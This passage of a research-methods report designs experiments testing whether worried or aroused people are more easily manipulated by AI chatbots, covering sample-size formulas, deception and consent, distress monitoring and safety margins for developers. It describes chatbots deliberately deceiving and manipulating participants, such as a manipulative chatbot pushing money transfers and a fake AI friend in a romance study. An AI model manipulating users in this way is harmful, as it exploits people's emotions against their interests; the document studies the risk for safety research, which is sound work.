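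Both groups hear the same facts and face the same odds, so the experiment separates the effect of emotion from the effects of information and stakes. The emotion concerns the decision itself and the chatbot offers immediate relief, the conditions under which Loewenstein's theory predicts the largest effect. The fear and anger ratings in step 3 would show which emotion people felt.

The manipulative chatbot should use the same prepared arguments with everyone. The assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) similarly gave identical counterarguments in every condition. If the model could adapt, it might behave differently towards worried people, and researchers could not tell whether a difference in persuasion came from the model's behaviour or from people's susceptibility. A second experiment could let the model adapt and measure the combined effect.

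The main result is a difference between two differences. Suppose participants move these average amounts:

| | Neutral chatbot | Manipulative chatbot | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | £1.00 | £1.40 | £0.40 |
| Aroused | £1.60 | £2.40 | £0.80 |

The interaction effect is £0.80 − £0.40 = £0.40. Worry alone accounts for another £0.60, which people transfer even with the neutral chatbot. Letting people reverse the transfer shows whether the effect lasts once they calm down. If worried people take most of their money back, a waiting period before large transfers might protect them.

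Researchers should analyse everyone they randomised, including people the clip didn't worry. People who quit before the decision would count as having moved nothing. Researchers could also report how much the result changes under different assumptions about missing ratings. Menzel and colleagues kept all 254 people in their main analysis, even though a third missed the one-week survey.

By contrast, Shi and colleagues excluded people if either side of the conversation sent fewer than three messages. They had announced this rule in advance, but people who dislike talking to an AI may write less, so the rule could exclude them.

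Researchers also need to choose the scale for comparing effects in advance. Suppose manipulation raises the share who transfer everything from 5% to 10% among calm people and from 40% to 50% among worried ones. The effect on worried people is twice as large in percentage points but smaller as an odds ratio (1.5 against 2.1). Percentage points are better for estimating how many extra people a chatbot would harm.

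If the only comparison were a neutral chatbot, the experiment could not show whether worry makes people more susceptible to manipulation in particular or to any recommendation. Adding a chatbot that persuades honestly would answer that question, but it would require two more groups.

### How many people it would need

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number needed is:

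people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 392 people per group, or about 784 in total.

The interaction compares four averages instead of two, and each adds its own random error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

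Detecting an interaction of 0.2 therefore takes 784 people in each of four groups, or about 3,136 in total, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 12,500 in total. If manipulation moves calm people by 0.2 standard deviations, the larger interaction means that emotion doubles the effect, and the smaller means that emotion increases it by half. Detecting that doubling takes four times as many people as detecting the original effect.

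In the invented results above, if the standard deviation of the amount moved is £2, the effect on calm people and the interaction are both 0.2 standard deviations. With 3,136 people, the 95% margin of error for the interaction would be about 0.14 standard deviations. An estimate of zero would therefore make it unlikely that this kind of worry doubles the effect.

Most existing studies of AI persuasion could not have detected such an interaction, even if they had recorded emotion. The table shows the smallest interaction that each of four studies could have detected with 80% power, generously assuming that its participants had split evenly into four groups.

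| Study and comparison | People | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, hint against peaceful farewell | about 390 | 0.57 |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | 407 | 0.56 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,035 | 0.35 |
| Akbulut and colleagues, explicit steering against cards, average for one subject | about 2,240 | 0.24 |

With 407 people, researchers would have only a 17% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2, and smaller studies would have an even lower chance. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* calculated that it needed 35 people for its paired comparisons, because it was designed to detect effects of 0.5 standard deviations.

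Researchers who rely on the moods people arrive in are also unlikely to get an even split between hot and calm states. If only 10% arrive in a hot state, detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes about 8,700 people, compared with 3,136 for an even split.

A weak emotion induction increases the required sample even further. In the rigged game, about 55% of players in the aroused groups responded as intended. If only those players became more susceptible, an interaction of 0.2 among them would shrink to 0.11 across everyone randomised, and detecting it would take about 10,400 people. Piloting a better film clip would be cheaper than recruiting 7,000 more participants.

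Adjusting for people's ratings before the conversation multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the ratings before and after. With a correlation of 0.7, the belief measure would need about 1,600 people. The transfer has no earlier value to adjust for, so the full experiment still needs 3,136 people and should recruit about 3,500 if 10% are likely to drop out.

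The other method is to test the same people in all four conditions, as in the phone design. If their answers correlate at 0.5 across conversations, about 392 people could provide the same precision. But repeated testing is a drawback when an experiment depends on deception, which works best the first time a person takes part.

### Consent, deception and distress

Participants should know before they start that the study may worry them, that the chatbot may not be honest, and that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. This warning may make the manipulation less effective. Leaving it out would avoid that problem but deny people a fair chance to refuse. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit denied people that chance.

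The ethics board for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* allowed deception on four conditions: the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, disclosure would have defeated the study's purpose, no alternative without deception was feasible, and participants got an immediate explanation and could delete their data. The first condition would be the hardest to meet in an experiment that deliberately frightens people, so the fear would have to stay close to what people feel in ordinary life.

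A debriefing works only if participants take it in. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. Debriefing can also hurt participants. After a week of messages, one participant in the romance study said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers had limited the study to seven days partly because of such attachment. A similar study should offer participants someone to talk to after the debriefing, as well as a form to read.

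To limit distress, researchers can screen people beforehand and monitor them during the study. The romance study used keyword alerts and twice-daily reviews by staff. A moderate warning sign would have paused both chats and prompted a phone call that day, and a severe one would have ended the session and prompted a referral to counselling. Kirk and colleagues gave people a button to stop a conversation and alert the researchers, which participants used only for technical problems.

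No participant in the romance study had an adverse event, but with 22 people the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. Larger experiments need a rule for stopping altogether. For example, an independent monitor could pause recruitment if more than 1% of the first 500 participants leave more distressed than they arrived.

Excluding vulnerable people protects them from the experiment but leaves developers without evidence about the users they may harm most. The full experiment should exclude people who are in crisis or have recently had large losses, because it involves frightening participants and lying to them. Studies that involve neither could include these people, with clinicians involved.

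What participants are persuaded to choose should be harmless too. Akbulut and colleagues invented their charities, funds and supplements, so nobody could lose savings on them after the study. They also stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look the charities up. This removed a defence people usually have, so the chatbot may have seemed more persuasive than it would be in ordinary life.

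### States that researchers cannot ethically produce

These limits arguably exclude the emotional states that matter most, since no ethics board would let researchers terrify people about their children or make them fall in love with a fraudster. An experiment with a £5 bonus could find no interaction between emotion and manipulation, and a developer might wrongly conclude that panic doesn't make people easier to manipulate.

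Researchers can test several mild doses of an emotion and look for a trend. If susceptibility rises from calm to slightly worried to moderately worried people, it may be higher still in very frightened people. This design can show that emotion affects susceptibility, but not how large the effect becomes at higher doses, because the trend may not continue. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking AI produced the most attachment and that the most intense version produced less. Anyone who had tested only the milder versions would have predicted the opposite. Susceptibility could likewise peak before fear becomes extreme, for example if terror leaves people unable to act.

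Researchers can also study people who already feel strong emotions that the study didn't cause, such as patients waiting for a biopsy result. This avoids the ethical problem of frightening participants, but it would still be wrong to manipulate these patients into a bad decision.

A beneficial goal makes that problem easier to solve. A chatbot could try to persuade anxious patients to write down questions for their doctor, or panicked savers to wait a day before moving money. If it gave honest reasons and persuaded upset people more than calm ones, that would be evidence that emotion makes people easier to persuade. It would be weaker evidence about manipulation, because upset people might accept good advice more readily and still notice a lie, or they might be worse at telling the two apart. Using deceptive tactics for a good purpose would test manipulation more directly, but it would still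 bypass participants' reasoning and would need their consent in advance.

When no experiment is possible, developers can add an explicit safety margin. Suppose a company considers an effect of 10 points unacceptable, and its model has an effect of 4 points on calm volunteers. If the effect could be three times as large on people in extreme states, the company should plan for 12 points and restrict the model until better evidence justifies a smaller margin. The factor of three would be a judgement, but a published factor is easier to challenge than the usual unstated assumption that calm and frightened people respond alike.

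Using the same margin for every model would leave their ranking unchanged, and that ranking may be wrong. Tests with simulated users could help set a margin for each model, since one that presses distressed users harder should get a larger margin than one that becomes more careful. A company that sets the margin too high may withhold a model that would have helped frightened people, so companies have a reason to pay for experiments that could reduce it.
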